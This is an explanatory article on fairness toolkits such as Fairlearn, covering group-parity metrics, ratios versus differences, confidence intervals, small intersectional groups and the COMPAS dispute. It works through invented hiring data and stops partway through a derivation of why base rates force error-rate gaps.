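# Fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn: what group-parity metrics and fairness audits can and cannot establish

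## What is a fairness toolkit, and what does it take as given?

A fairness toolkit is a software library or dashboard that compares how a predictive model treats different groups of people. The model might screen loan applications, rank job applicants or pick patients for extra care. Its developer gives the toolkit the model's predictions, the recorded outcomes and each person's group. The toolkit returns figures such as the share of women and the share of men whom the model recommends. Toolkits usually also include mitigation algorithms, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022). These change the data, the training or the decisions to bring the groups' figures closer together.

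The best-known toolkits date from 2018. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, several of which no model can satisfy at once. Researchers had already written code to test for fairness, but much of it was scattered across repositories created for their own analyses. The toolkits gathered this code into packages that working data scientists could install.

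### One model and 300 people

Suppose a company wants software to screen job applicants, an example that also appears in Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*. The company has records of past hires' schooling, previous jobs and test results, which are the features, or model inputs. It also has each person's later job evaluation, good or poor, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The trained model computes a score between 0 and 1 from an applicant's features, and the company picks a threshold, say 0.5. Applicants who score at or above the threshold get a positive prediction ("recommend"), and the rest get a negative one. Sex is the sensitive feature, the attribute by which the company groups people for comparison, and it need not be a model input.

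The company tests the model on 300 past employees whose files were not used in training. The counts below are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good evaluation, recommended (true positives) | 80 | 24 |
| Good evaluation, not recommended (false negatives) | 20 | 16 |
| Poor evaluation, recommended (false positives) | 20 | 6 |
| Poor evaluation, not recommended (true negatives) | 80 | 54 |
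| All | 200 | 100 |

Nearly every figure in a fairness toolkit comes from dividing one of these counts, or a sum of them, by another.

| Rate | Definition | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | recommended ÷ all | 100/200 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Base rate | good evaluations ÷ all | 100/200 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
| True positive rate | recommended with good evaluation ÷ all with good evaluation | 80/100 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% |
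| False positive rate | recommended with poor evaluation ÷ all with poor evaluation | 20/100 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Precision | recommended with good evaluation ÷ all recommended | 80/100 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |

The true positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. The true positive rate is the share whom the model recommended among the people who did well, and precision is the share who did well among the people whom the model recommended. In this example, precision is the same for both sexes, but the model recommended 60% of the women with good evaluations and 80% of the men with good evaluations. Overall accuracy, the share of predictions that match the record, is 80% for men and 78% for women, so a company that checked only accuracy would find almost nothing wrong.

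Men also have the higher false positive rate, which favours them in hiring because a false positive is an interview for someone who would go on to get a poor evaluation. In a model that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, a false positive may mean jail. The formula is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the setting can tell whether a higher rate helps or harms a group.

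### What goes in and what comes out

Fairlearn needs three columns of data, with one row per person: the recorded outcome, the prediction and the sensitive feature. Its main tool is an object called MetricFrame (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023, *Fairlearn*). The user gives MetricFrame the three columns and one or more performance measures, and it computes each measure separately for each group. The result is called a disaggregated metric. The output is a table with the value for each group and for everyone together, from which the user can get the difference or ratio between groups, called a parity gap. For the company above, the selection rates would be 0.50 and 0.30, giving a parity gap of 0.20 as a difference or 0.60 as a ratio.

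That list of inputs includes neither the applicants' features nor the model. Assessment alone needs only a spreadsheet with three columns. Fairlearn can therefore compare groups under almost any model, including one whose workings nobody outside the vendor has seen. For the same reason, its output doesn't explain why a gap exists.

Other toolkits require a little more input from the user. In AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's library, the user must name the privileged group and the favourable outcome. Aequitas, a toolkit from the University of Chicago, compares every group with a reference group. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Aequitas* that this could be the largest group, the group with the lowest value on the measure, or a historically favoured one. In the example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.60 with men as the reference group and 1.67 with women. The data are the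 same in both cases, but a reader's impression may depend on which ratio they see.

### Fairlearn and its neighbours

Miro Dudík of Microsoft Research started Fairlearn in 2018 as companion code to a research paper, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. The package offered one mitigation algorithm for yes-or-no predictions. Dudík and a colleague, Hanna Wallach, then tried to bring the work into industry. According to the project history in Fairlearn's *About Us*, they found that practitioners usually had more basic fairness problems to deal with first, and that few needed to repair a yes-or-no classifier. Many needed a way to assess a system, so assessment became a central part of the package.

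In May 2020, Dudík, Wallach and two co-authors described the enlarged project in a white paper, Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020). The project then consisted of an interactive dashboard and three mitigation algorithms. It moved to independent governance in 2021 and has been a community effort since, though three of the six maintainers who co-wrote the 2023 paper still worked at Microsoft. Microsoft now keeps the dashboard in a separate product, and Fairlearn draws plainer charts. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, released in June 2026, contains maintenance changes, such as support for a newer version of Python, a repair to one algorithm and additions to the reference pages.

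Fairlearn's maintainers publish a comparison of fairness toolkits, with release dates as of June 2026. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) reports which toolkits suggest 80% as the minimum acceptable ratio, a figure from a US employment guideline. The table combines these sources and adds audit-AI, a library from the hiring-software company pymetrics.

| Toolkit | What it offers | Suggests an 80% threshold | Latest release |
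|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Assessment with almost any performance measure; mitigation | No | 0.14.0, June 2026 |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | Large catalogue of metrics and mitigation algorithms | Yes | 0.6.1, April 2024 |
| Aequitas | Auditing and reports | Yes | 1.1.0, February 2026 |
| audit-AI (pymetrics) | Tests for group differences in hiring and similar decisions | Yes | Last code change July 2020 |
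| Fairness Indicators (Google) | Evaluation and monitoring by group in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework | Not surveyed | 0.52.0, June 2026 |
| What-If Tool (Google) | Interactive exploration of a model by subgroup | Not surveyed | 1.8.1, October 2021 |

The date for audit-AI comes from Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for its code, *audit-AI*. Age matters when choosing a toolkit because unmaintained code tends to stop working with current versions of the libraries it depends on. AIF360 had the broadest range of features at its launch, with 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, and the open-source foundation LF AI (2020) accepted it as an incubation project. By June 2026, it had gone more than two years without a release. Fairlearn had already overtaken it in downloads by February 2022, with about 392,000 to AIF360's 179,000, according to Watkins and Chen.

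Users can struggle to choose from a long list of metrics. When the Chicago team tried Aequitas on real projects before its release, both data scientists and policymakers complained that they could not navigate the metrics or relate them to the problem at hand. The team responded with a "fairness tree", a chart of questions that leads the user to a metric. IBM's designers had a similar problem with an early mock-up of their web demonstration, which asked users to pick a dataset, one or two attributes and a single metric from a list of up to five. This overwhelmed even people who knew the field, so the designers removed most of those choices. The change made the demonstration easier to use, but it did not make choosing a metric easier for someone with a real system to assess.

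The lists are long but incomplete. Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025), who introduce a rival package in *seeBias*, point out that neither AIF360 nor Fairlearn directly implements a comparison of calibration between groups, and that both neglect ranking. A model is calibrated if its scores match actual outcome rates, so that about 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 go on to get a good evaluation. Ranking concerns whether people who do well get higher scores than people who do badly, regardless of group. The table of counts above can't show either, because it records only whether applicants passed the threshold, so an applicant at 0.51 and an applicant at 0.98 both appear as "recommended". Losing the scores is a serious problem for a company that interviews the highest-scoring applicants first.

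Ning and colleagues illustrate the point with records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in the United States and a simple model that predicts who will reoffend within two years. Calibration plots showed that the model overestimated the risk for Black women. More starkly, the spread of scores showed that Black people who did not reoffend had received scores similar to those of white people of the same sex who did. Their other case is weaker as a criticism of the older libraries. Among 11,730 cardiac-arrest patients, gaps in true and false positive rates were small, but precision was notably lower for Black patients. Precision is a standard measure that MetricFrame can split by group, so the problem in that case was which metrics people habitually check.

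### Harm in place of bias

*Fairness in Machine Learning*, a chapter of Fairlearn's user guide, defines unfairness by the harm a system does to people, rather than by the cause of that harm or the intent behind it. A system may treat a group badly because old prejudices shaped the data, because the data contain few members of the group, or because of some feature of the system itself. These causes overlap and aggravate one another, and they are often hard to tell apart. For this reason, Fairlearn's maintainers also avoid the words "bias" and "debiasing" when they describe what the software does. The white paper adds that unfairness has so many social and technical sources that nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair.

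IBM's team, Bellamy and colleagues, instead define bias as a systematic error, and a fairness metric as a measure of the unwanted bias that favours privileged groups. Both libraries would still find the same 20-point difference in the company's selection rates. Fairlearn's usage fits that output better, since three columns of data cannot show an error's source. The data cannot establish "harm" either, because whether the difference hurt anyone depends on what a recommendation is worth and on what happened to the women who did not get one.

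The user guide describes four types of harm and states that the list is incomplete. Allocation harms occur when a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information, as in hiring, school admissions and lending. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some people than for others, even if it withholds nothing, as when face recognition fails more often for people with darker skin. Stereotyping harms occur when a system's output perpetuates a stereotype, as a search engine's autocomplete suggestions can. Erasure harms occur when a system behaves as if a group or its works did not exist. The guide's example is a text generator that provides no information about female scientists of the 1800s.

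Fairlearn suits the first two types of harm best, "since these are easiest to measure", as its maintainers put it. A hiring decision or a failed face match can be recorded as a row in a table, with a person, a group and a result. Stereotyping is harder to record this way. In an example from the white paper, a translation program turns the Turkish *O bir hemşire* into "She is a nurse", although the pronoun *o* can mean either "he" or "she". The translation is permissible, and nobody has been refused anything. The harm lies in a pattern across many sentences and in its effect on readers, neither of which has a column in the table.

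Much of what text-generating systems do is of this second kind. A chatbot's answer usually has no single correct outcome on record, and the people it describes are often not the chatbot's users. Fairlearn's maintainers acknowledge that they have not yet looked at using the library on text or images, although its metrics work for any classifier, whatever its input. Suppose the company replaced its model with a language model that classifies each application as yes or no. Fairlearn could still use the three columns to compare the groups. If the same language model also wrote the rejection letters, and wrote more coldly to women, the three columns would not show the difference. Some toolkits have begun to address such cases. Oracle's *Release Notes* for March 2025 describe new measures of whether a language model is more toxic about one group than about another, though users first need a way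 to score toxicity.

### What the user brings

Even for hiring, where the data fit the tool well, a toolkit's results depend on decisions people made before they opened it, including which groups to compare. Somebody at the company decided to compare applicants by sex and to record sex as one of two values. The toolkit will not show a gap between native and non-native speakers, or between women over fifty and everyone else, unless the user supplies the columns for it. Comparing groups also leaves out a different idea of fairness, that two similar applicants should get similar predictions whatever groups they belong to.

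The toolkit also takes the recorded outcome as given. The company wants to know who would do the job well, but it has only managers' evaluations. If managers marked women down, or if women worked under worse conditions, a model can match the record closely and still misjudge the applicants. Suppose that ten of the 60 women with poor evaluations in fact did good work, and that the model, having learned from the same managers' evaluations, recommended none of the ten. The true positive rate for women is then 24 out of 50, or 48%, but the toolkit will still report 60%. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns that any comparison of true and false positive rates assumes that the recorded outcome is a valid measure in this sense. Selection rates avoid this problem because they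 don't use the recorded outcome, but they therefore also ignore any real information the evaluations hold about who can do the job.

The sample matters just as much. All 300 people in the example are past employees, since the company can't evaluate the work of applicants it rejected. If the company used to hire women only when their records were outstanding, the 100 women in the table differ from the women who will apply next month, and the model may work less well for these applicants than the table suggests. Because a parity gap describes one model on one set of data, Fairlearn's maintainers advise users to keep monitoring a model after its release and to check whether the people who work with it have changed their habits in response.

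Finally, a toolkit takes as given that there should be a model at all. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) observe in *FairLint-DL* that developers mostly apply AIF360, Fairlearn and the What-If Tool after training, when most of the work is done. Their own program examines a dataset before any model is trained on it, but by then someone has already decided what to predict and from which records. Fairlearn's user guide warns of a "solutionism trap", the assumption that the best answer to a problem involves technology, and Weerts and colleagues accept that a fairness assessment may sometimes lead a practitioner to argue against deploying a system. For the hiring company, that argument would depend partly on how well the software performs compared with the people who used to read the applications, and the three columns contain no data about those people.

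## How is a group gap computed, and when is it more than noise?

The common parity conditions differ in which rate they require to be equal across groups. In the usual notation, Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the recorded outcome, A is the sensitive feature, and 1 stands for a positive prediction or outcome. The selection rate of group a, written P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group that gets a positive prediction. Any other condition after the bar restricts the count further, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the share of positive predictions among only those members of group a whose recorded outcome is positive.

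- Demographic parity holds if P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group, which means equal selection rates.
- Equal opportunity holds if P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group, which means equal true positive rates.
- Equalized odds holds if both P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) are the same for every group, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

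Real models rarely meet any of these exactly, so toolkits report how far off a model is:

difference = largest group rate − smallest group rate

ratio = smallest group rate ÷ largest group rate

Parity means a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Equalized odds involves two rates, so Fairlearn computes a gap for each and returns the worse of the two. For the hiring company's model, the equalized odds difference is 0.20, which comes from the true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60. The equalized odds ratio is 0.50, which comes from the false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.10. A reader who sees only the difference and the ratio would not know that they refer to different kinds of error.

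### Eighteen rows in MetricFrame

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* works through the calculation on a made-up dataset of 18 people in groups a, b and c. MetricFrame computes each measure for everyone together (the `overall` property) and for each group (`by_group`). It prints the results as decimals, but the underlying fractions are more informative.

| | People | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
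|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Group b | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0/1 = 0.00 |
| Group c | 8 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Everyone | 18 | 10/18 = 0.56 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Difference | | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Ratio | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The last two rows come from the methods `difference()` and `ratio()`, which by default compare the highest group value with the lowest. The user can instead compare each group with the overall figure, and MetricFrame then returns the largest departure from it. For selection rates, the largest difference is 0.19, between group a's rate and the overall rate.

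The equalized odds difference is 1.0, the worst possible value, and it depends on three people. Two members of group a have negative outcomes, and the model gave both of them positive predictions. Only one member of group b has a negative outcome, and the model predicted it correctly. If that prediction had been wrong, the groups' false positive rates would range from 0.67 to 1.00, and the equalized odds difference would drop to 0.33. The selection rate difference also depends on very few predictions. If one of the three positive predictions in group a were negative, all three groups would have a selection rate of 0.50, and the difference would drop from 0.25 to zero.

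The user guide recommends adding a count of people to the metrics so that users can spot groups this small. Even the count can mislead, because group b has six members but its false positive rate is based only on the one member whose true label is negative.

Fairlearn also has functions that return only the final number, such as `demographic_parity_difference`. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of Hilde Weerts's online textbook, describes a model trained on synthetic hiring data that has a demographic parity difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.48. The table by group shows selection rates of 22.6% for men, 14.9% for women and 10.8% for non-binary applicants. The women's rate could be anywhere between the other two without changing either summary figure. Weerts recommends the single numbers for routine monitoring and the full table for understanding a model.

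### Ratio or difference?

The ratio and the difference can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose a scholarship programme accepts 2% of applicants from one group and 1% from another. The ratio is 0.5, which looks alarming, and the difference is 0.01, which looks trivial. Now suppose a bank's fraud filter approves 99% of one group's payments and 98% of another's. The difference is again 0.01 and the ratio is 0.99, so both look close to perfect, but the filter blocks the second group's payments twice as often (2% compared with 1%).

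A difference has the same size whether one counts acceptances or rejections, but a ratio does not. The hiring company recommends 50% of men and 30% of women, so its ratio for recommendations is 0.60. It turns down 50% of men and 70% of women, so its ratio for rejections is 0.71. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) warns lawyers about this, because US housing cases usually compare rejection rates and employment cases compare selection rates. The article also gives an example in which the ratio and the difference rank two policies differently. One policy affects 4% of a protected group and 1% of everyone else, for a ratio of 4 and a difference of 3 percentage points. The other affects 88% and 80%, for a ratio of 1.1 and a difference of 8 points.

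In 2020, the US Department of Labor office that oversees federal contractors adopted one scale for the ratio of selection rates and another for the difference between them. The office was "very likely" to treat a gap as practically significant if the ratio was below 0.7, and unlikely to if the difference was two percentage points or less. The scholarship programme would fall at opposite ends of the two scales. The office intended the difference scale for such cases, where selection rates are so low that a poor ratio affects very few applicants. Neither measure is better in general, and a report that gives both groups' selection rates lets readers calculate the ratio and the difference.

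### Sampling error

All these figures describe the people in the test data, but the company wants to know how the model will treat future applicants. A different 300 employees would have produced somewhat different rates. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a rate p among n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the gap between two separate groups, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimated gap is a 95% confidence interval. About 95% of intervals built this way from fresh samples would contain the true gap.

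| Hiring company | Men | Women | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100/200 | 30/100 | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| True positive rate | 80/100 | 24/40 | 0.20 | 0.087 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| False positive rate | 20/100 | 6/60 | 0.10 | 0.056 | −0.01 to 0.21 |

The first two gaps are the same size, but the second is much less certain because only 40 women had good evaluations. The interval for the gap in false positive rates includes zero, so the company can't rule out that the true rates are equal.

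The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many people. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the gap would have favoured women by the same amount. The larger firm's gap is clearly more meaningful, as the paper says, but its 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.22, which includes zero, so a hundred people per group is too few to establish a ten-point gap at these rates.

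When there is no convenient formula for a measure's confidence interval, the bootstrap can estimate one by resampling the data. The program draws a new dataset of the same size from the original rows, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes the gap, repeats the process many times and reports a range of the results. Fairlearn added this to MetricFrame in *v0.10.0*. An example in Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* splits 18 predictions between a group of seven and a group of eleven, with selection rates of 0.71 and 0.45. Over 100 resamples, the middle 68% of results run from 0.50 to 0.89 for the smaller group and from 0.33 to 0.58 for the larger one, and a 95% range would be wider.

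Those two ranges overlap, but Fairlearn's maintainers warn users not to treat overlap as a sign of equality. The 95% intervals for the hiring company's true positive rates are 0.72 to 0.88 for men and 0.45 to 0.75 for women. These overlap, yet the interval for the gap itself excludes zero. For this reason, the article on fair housing cases recommends testing the difference directly.

The bootstrap has a worse problem with very small groups, because it can only repeat people already in the data. In the 18-row example, the one member of group b with a negative outcome got a negative prediction. The group's false positive rate is therefore 0 in every resample that includes this person, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about a rate estimated from one case. The formula has the same flaw, since p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi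 and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula only when there are at least 30 selected and 30 unselected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it switches to a Bayesian calculation that in effect adds one imaginary person to each of these four counts. This keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width, but it requires an assumption about the rates before anyone has seen the data.

A confidence interval does not correct for an unrepresentative sample, such as the hiring company's past employees. The maintainers consider this the limitation most likely to cause problems in practice.

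### Why the largest gap is too large

Noise also tends to inflate the usual summary of a group gap, the highest group rate minus the lowest. Suppose a model selects every group at the same true rate of 50%, and the test data contain five groups of 100 people. Each group's observed rate has a standard error of 0.05, so some land a little above 50% and others a little below. The summary compares the two groups that chance moved furthest apart, so the expected gap is about 0.12, although the true gap is zero. The expected gap grows quickly if the same 500 people are split into more, smaller groups.

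| Groups | People in each | True gap | Expected observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 25 | 0 | 0.37 |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary of group gaps they examined, including the largest-minus-smallest difference, the ratio and the average distance from the mean. When they simulated 5,000 people divided into between five and 150 groups, every summary overstated the true disparity. The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes with different numbers of groups. A team that checks a text classifier across 15 age groups and 40 languages will tend to find a bigger gap for language even if the model's performance varies equally across both, and may work on the wrong problem.

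Their remedy is to summarise the spread with the variance of the group rates, because the bias then has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

One can estimate the last term and subtract it. For the five groups of 100, each squared standard error is 0.0025. The observed variance will average 0.0025 as well, so the corrected figure averages zero. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, they set it to zero.)

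Bootstrapping this corrected figure requires a second correction. The original sample contains noise and each resample adds more, so the correction has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues tested this with 100 groups of 50 people, all with the same true rate. Neither the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval nor the singly corrected one contained the true variance in any of 1,000 runs, while the "double-corrected" interval contained it in 99.7% of them. When the true rates differed, the ordinary interval contained the true variance in 15% of runs, the singly corrected one in 68%, and the double-corrected one in 95%.

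They then tried it on real data, using a model that predicts income from US census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity in true positive rates across both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero in both cases. Some groups were tiny, with people over 85 making up 0.1% of the test data.

In 2022, Lum and colleagues criticized Fairlearn for giving no measure of uncertainty for its gaps. It now provides one using an ordinary bootstrap, but the result is easy to misread. Fairlearn's `difference()` always subtracts the smaller value from the larger, so it is never negative, and chance variation in either direction makes it bigger. If two groups of 100 both have observed selection rates of 50%, the gap in the sample is zero, but the median gap across resamples is about 0.05, and the 95% range reaches 0.16. A range entirely above zero is therefore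 no evidence of a real gap. It is safer to pick two groups and subtract one rate from the other in a fixed order, so that the result can be negative. The corrected variance also avoids the problem, but most people would find a variance of 0.01 hard to interpret, and it doesn't identify which groups differ.

### Intersecting groups

Comparing groups on one attribute at a time can miss a gap. Suppose a model selects 70% each of Black men and white women, and 30% each of white men and Black women, and the four groups are the same size. The model then selects 50% of men and of women, and 50% of Black people and of white people. The gap is zero by sex and by race, but 0.40 across the four groups. Groups defined by a combination of attributes are called intersectional, and MetricFrame can compute its measures for them.

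Groups get small quickly as attributes are combined. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), 2,689 of 5,000 diabetes patients were women, 620 of those women were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Combining race, age and sex gave 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten people. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A dataset of 100,000 people would have an average of 39 in each group.

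In groups this small, even a severe disadvantage may be impossible to detect statistically. The model in the diabetes example refers 20% of all patients for extra care. If it referred every group at that same rate, it would still refer none of the six Hispanic women over 80 about one time in four by chance. Ferrara and colleagues call this a resolution limit. They calculate that when a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

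Small groups also produce false alarms. Ferrara and colleagues split a dataset of criminal defendants at random 20 times, retrained their model each time and flagged any group whose selection rate was more than ten points away from everyone else's. One small group was flagged in about half of the splits, but their own test found in every split that the data did not establish a gap. In the census income data, they found the opposite error, where the ten-point threshold missed a smaller gap that was clearly real given the size of the group.

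Even when a group is small, the data can sometimes show that a gap is more than noise. In Weerts's hiring data, the model selected five of the 22 non-binary applicants with the top test score, or 23%. Weerts cautions that the true rate may be much higher or lower. The toolbox *meval* (2025) uses the Wilson interval for simple rates because it holds up better in small samples, and here that interval runs from 10% to 43%. The model selected 56% of the 107 men with the same score, which is well outside that range, so the direction of the gap is fairly clear even though its size is uncertain.

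That comparison would be less convincing if someone had found it by searching through dozens of groups. When there is no gap, a test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm one time in twenty. Herlihy and colleagues' 32 groups and six measures make 192 possible comparisons, so about ten would look significant even if the model had no true gaps. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, available in the EquiBoots toolkit, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 192 tests, the threshold for each is 0.026%. The correction controls false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups, which have the least data.

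Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with small groups, and each has a cost:

- Leave them out, or merge them into a category such as "other". Toolkits make this easy, and meval lets the user set a minimum size. Harm to those groups then never appears in the results.
- Multiply each gap by the group's share of the data, as Michael Kearns and colleagues suggested. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is only 0.007. Collecting more data until the group makes up 20% would raise it to 0.14, so a company would look fairer by not collecting the data.
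- Borrow information from related groups. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression in which a group's rate depends on its race, age and sex, plus a term for that particular combination, which stays near zero unless the data support it. In tests on hospital records, this gave much more accurate estimates for small groups than separate calculations did. But a harm confined to one small combination, as in the example of Black women and white men above, is the kind that such a method tends to smooth away.
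- Count only the part of a gap that noise can't explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines a "significant excess" as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The hiring company would score 0.09 on selection rates, 0.03 on true positive rates and 0 on false positive rates. A group with very few members will nearly always score 0, however the model treats it.

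These choices depend on where the burden of proof lies. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes that a model is fair until there is evidence otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes the reverse. Both ask whether the model performs well enough for every group, rather than equally well. The hiring model is 80% accurate for men and 78% for women. Using a one-sided 95% test for each group, the optimist could accept that accuracy is at least 85% for both sexes, because the test does not reject that claim. The pessimist would accept no minimum above 71%. More data would bring these two thresholds closer together.

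The optimist's rule gives a company a reason not to test too thoroughly, since sparse data can't refute anything. Himmelreich and colleagues checked for this incentive on 18 benchmark datasets and found that the optimist's score generally rose as they added data. But their models also improved with more data, so the result is less reassuring for a company that has already finished its model and is only deciding how thoroughly to test it.

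### What a gap of a given size supports

A gap of zero shows only that the rates matched in one sample. With 100 people in each group and selection rates of 50%, the interval around a zero gap extends 14 points on either side. Showing that two groups fare about equally requires choosing a margin first, then collecting enough data for the whole interval to fit inside it. For a margin of five points, that takes about 770 people per group, even if the observed gap is zero. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates across the 32 groups, but they concluded that their samples were too small to determine whether the rates differed.

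A small gap can be more than noise. If a lender approves 50.0% of a million applicants in one group and 49.8% of a million in another, the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.34 percentage points, which rules out chance as the whole explanation. The gap amounts to 2,000 fewer approvals in the second group, and whether that matters depends on what those people lost. A large gap with a narrow interval is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what caused the gap or whether the recorded outcomes are sound. Lum and colleagues note that small measured disparities don't guarantee a fair system, because the auditors may have measured the wrong thing or compared the wrong groups.

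Ferrara and colleagues present significance testing as a way to get rid of arbitrary thresholds, because it adjusts to group size. It removes the need to choose a maximum gap, but someone still has to choose the significance level, and Raghavan and Kim list 10%, 5% and 1% as conventional cut-offs. The test also checks only whether the gap is exactly zero. Hardly any two groups have exactly equal rates, so with enough data almost every model would fail.

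Any limit on the size of a gap has to be based on the gap's consequences, which vary with the decision. A five-point gap in who gets a cancer scan is more serious than the same gap in who sees a shoe advertisement. Fixed ratios are also a problem because they allow very different gaps at different selection rates. The 0.8 ratio that several toolkits borrow from US employment guidance permits a difference of 0.4 percentage points when the higher rate is 2%, and 18 points when it is 90%.

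## Why can a model pass one parity test and fail another?

The hiring company's model is correct for 80% of the men it recommends and 80% of the women. It therefore meets predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group, but it fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Some conflicts of this kind are specific to one model and a better model would remove them, while others follow from arithmetic and affect every model. Researchers worked out which conflicts are unavoidable after a public dispute in 2016 over software that American courts use.

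### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public-records request and matched them to court and jail records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which ProPublica published in May 2016, defines a reoffender as someone arrested again within two years, though an arrest is an imperfect stand-in for a new crime. The reporters counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said that medium and high scores get more attention from supervision agencies.

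| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (rated higher risk) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (100% minus true positive rate) | 28% | 48% |
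| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because two of its error rates differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that these were the wrong measures. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports the company's argument that a rating should be right equally often for both races, and that COMPAS met this standard. The table supports this claim fairly well for the higher-risk rating, where the gap in precision is four percentage points and its 95% interval just includes zero. It supports the claim less well for the low-risk rating, because 71% of the white defendants who received that rating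 did not reoffend, compared with 65% of the Black defendants. ProPublica answered that defendants see the matter very differently, particularly those whom the software had wrongly classified as future criminals.

Northpointe and ProPublica used the same counts but divided them by different totals. Northpointe took everyone rated higher risk and calculated what share reoffended, which is what a judge reading a score wants to know. ProPublica took everyone who did not reoffend and calculated what share COMPAS had rated higher risk, which is what those people would want to know.

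The data also contained a mistake that affects the two sides' figures differently. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters' dataset included too many reoffenders, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this barely changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But if both error rates stay the same, the lower base rate reduces precision for all defendants from 61% to about 52%, which means the higher-risk rating is wrong nearly half the time.

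### How base rates force a gap

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's finding and ProPublica's were connected. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The group then contains N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. Precision fixes the ratio between these two numbers. At 80% precision, for example, there is one false positive for every four true positives. In general:

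false positives = true positives × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Substituting the two expressions and dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

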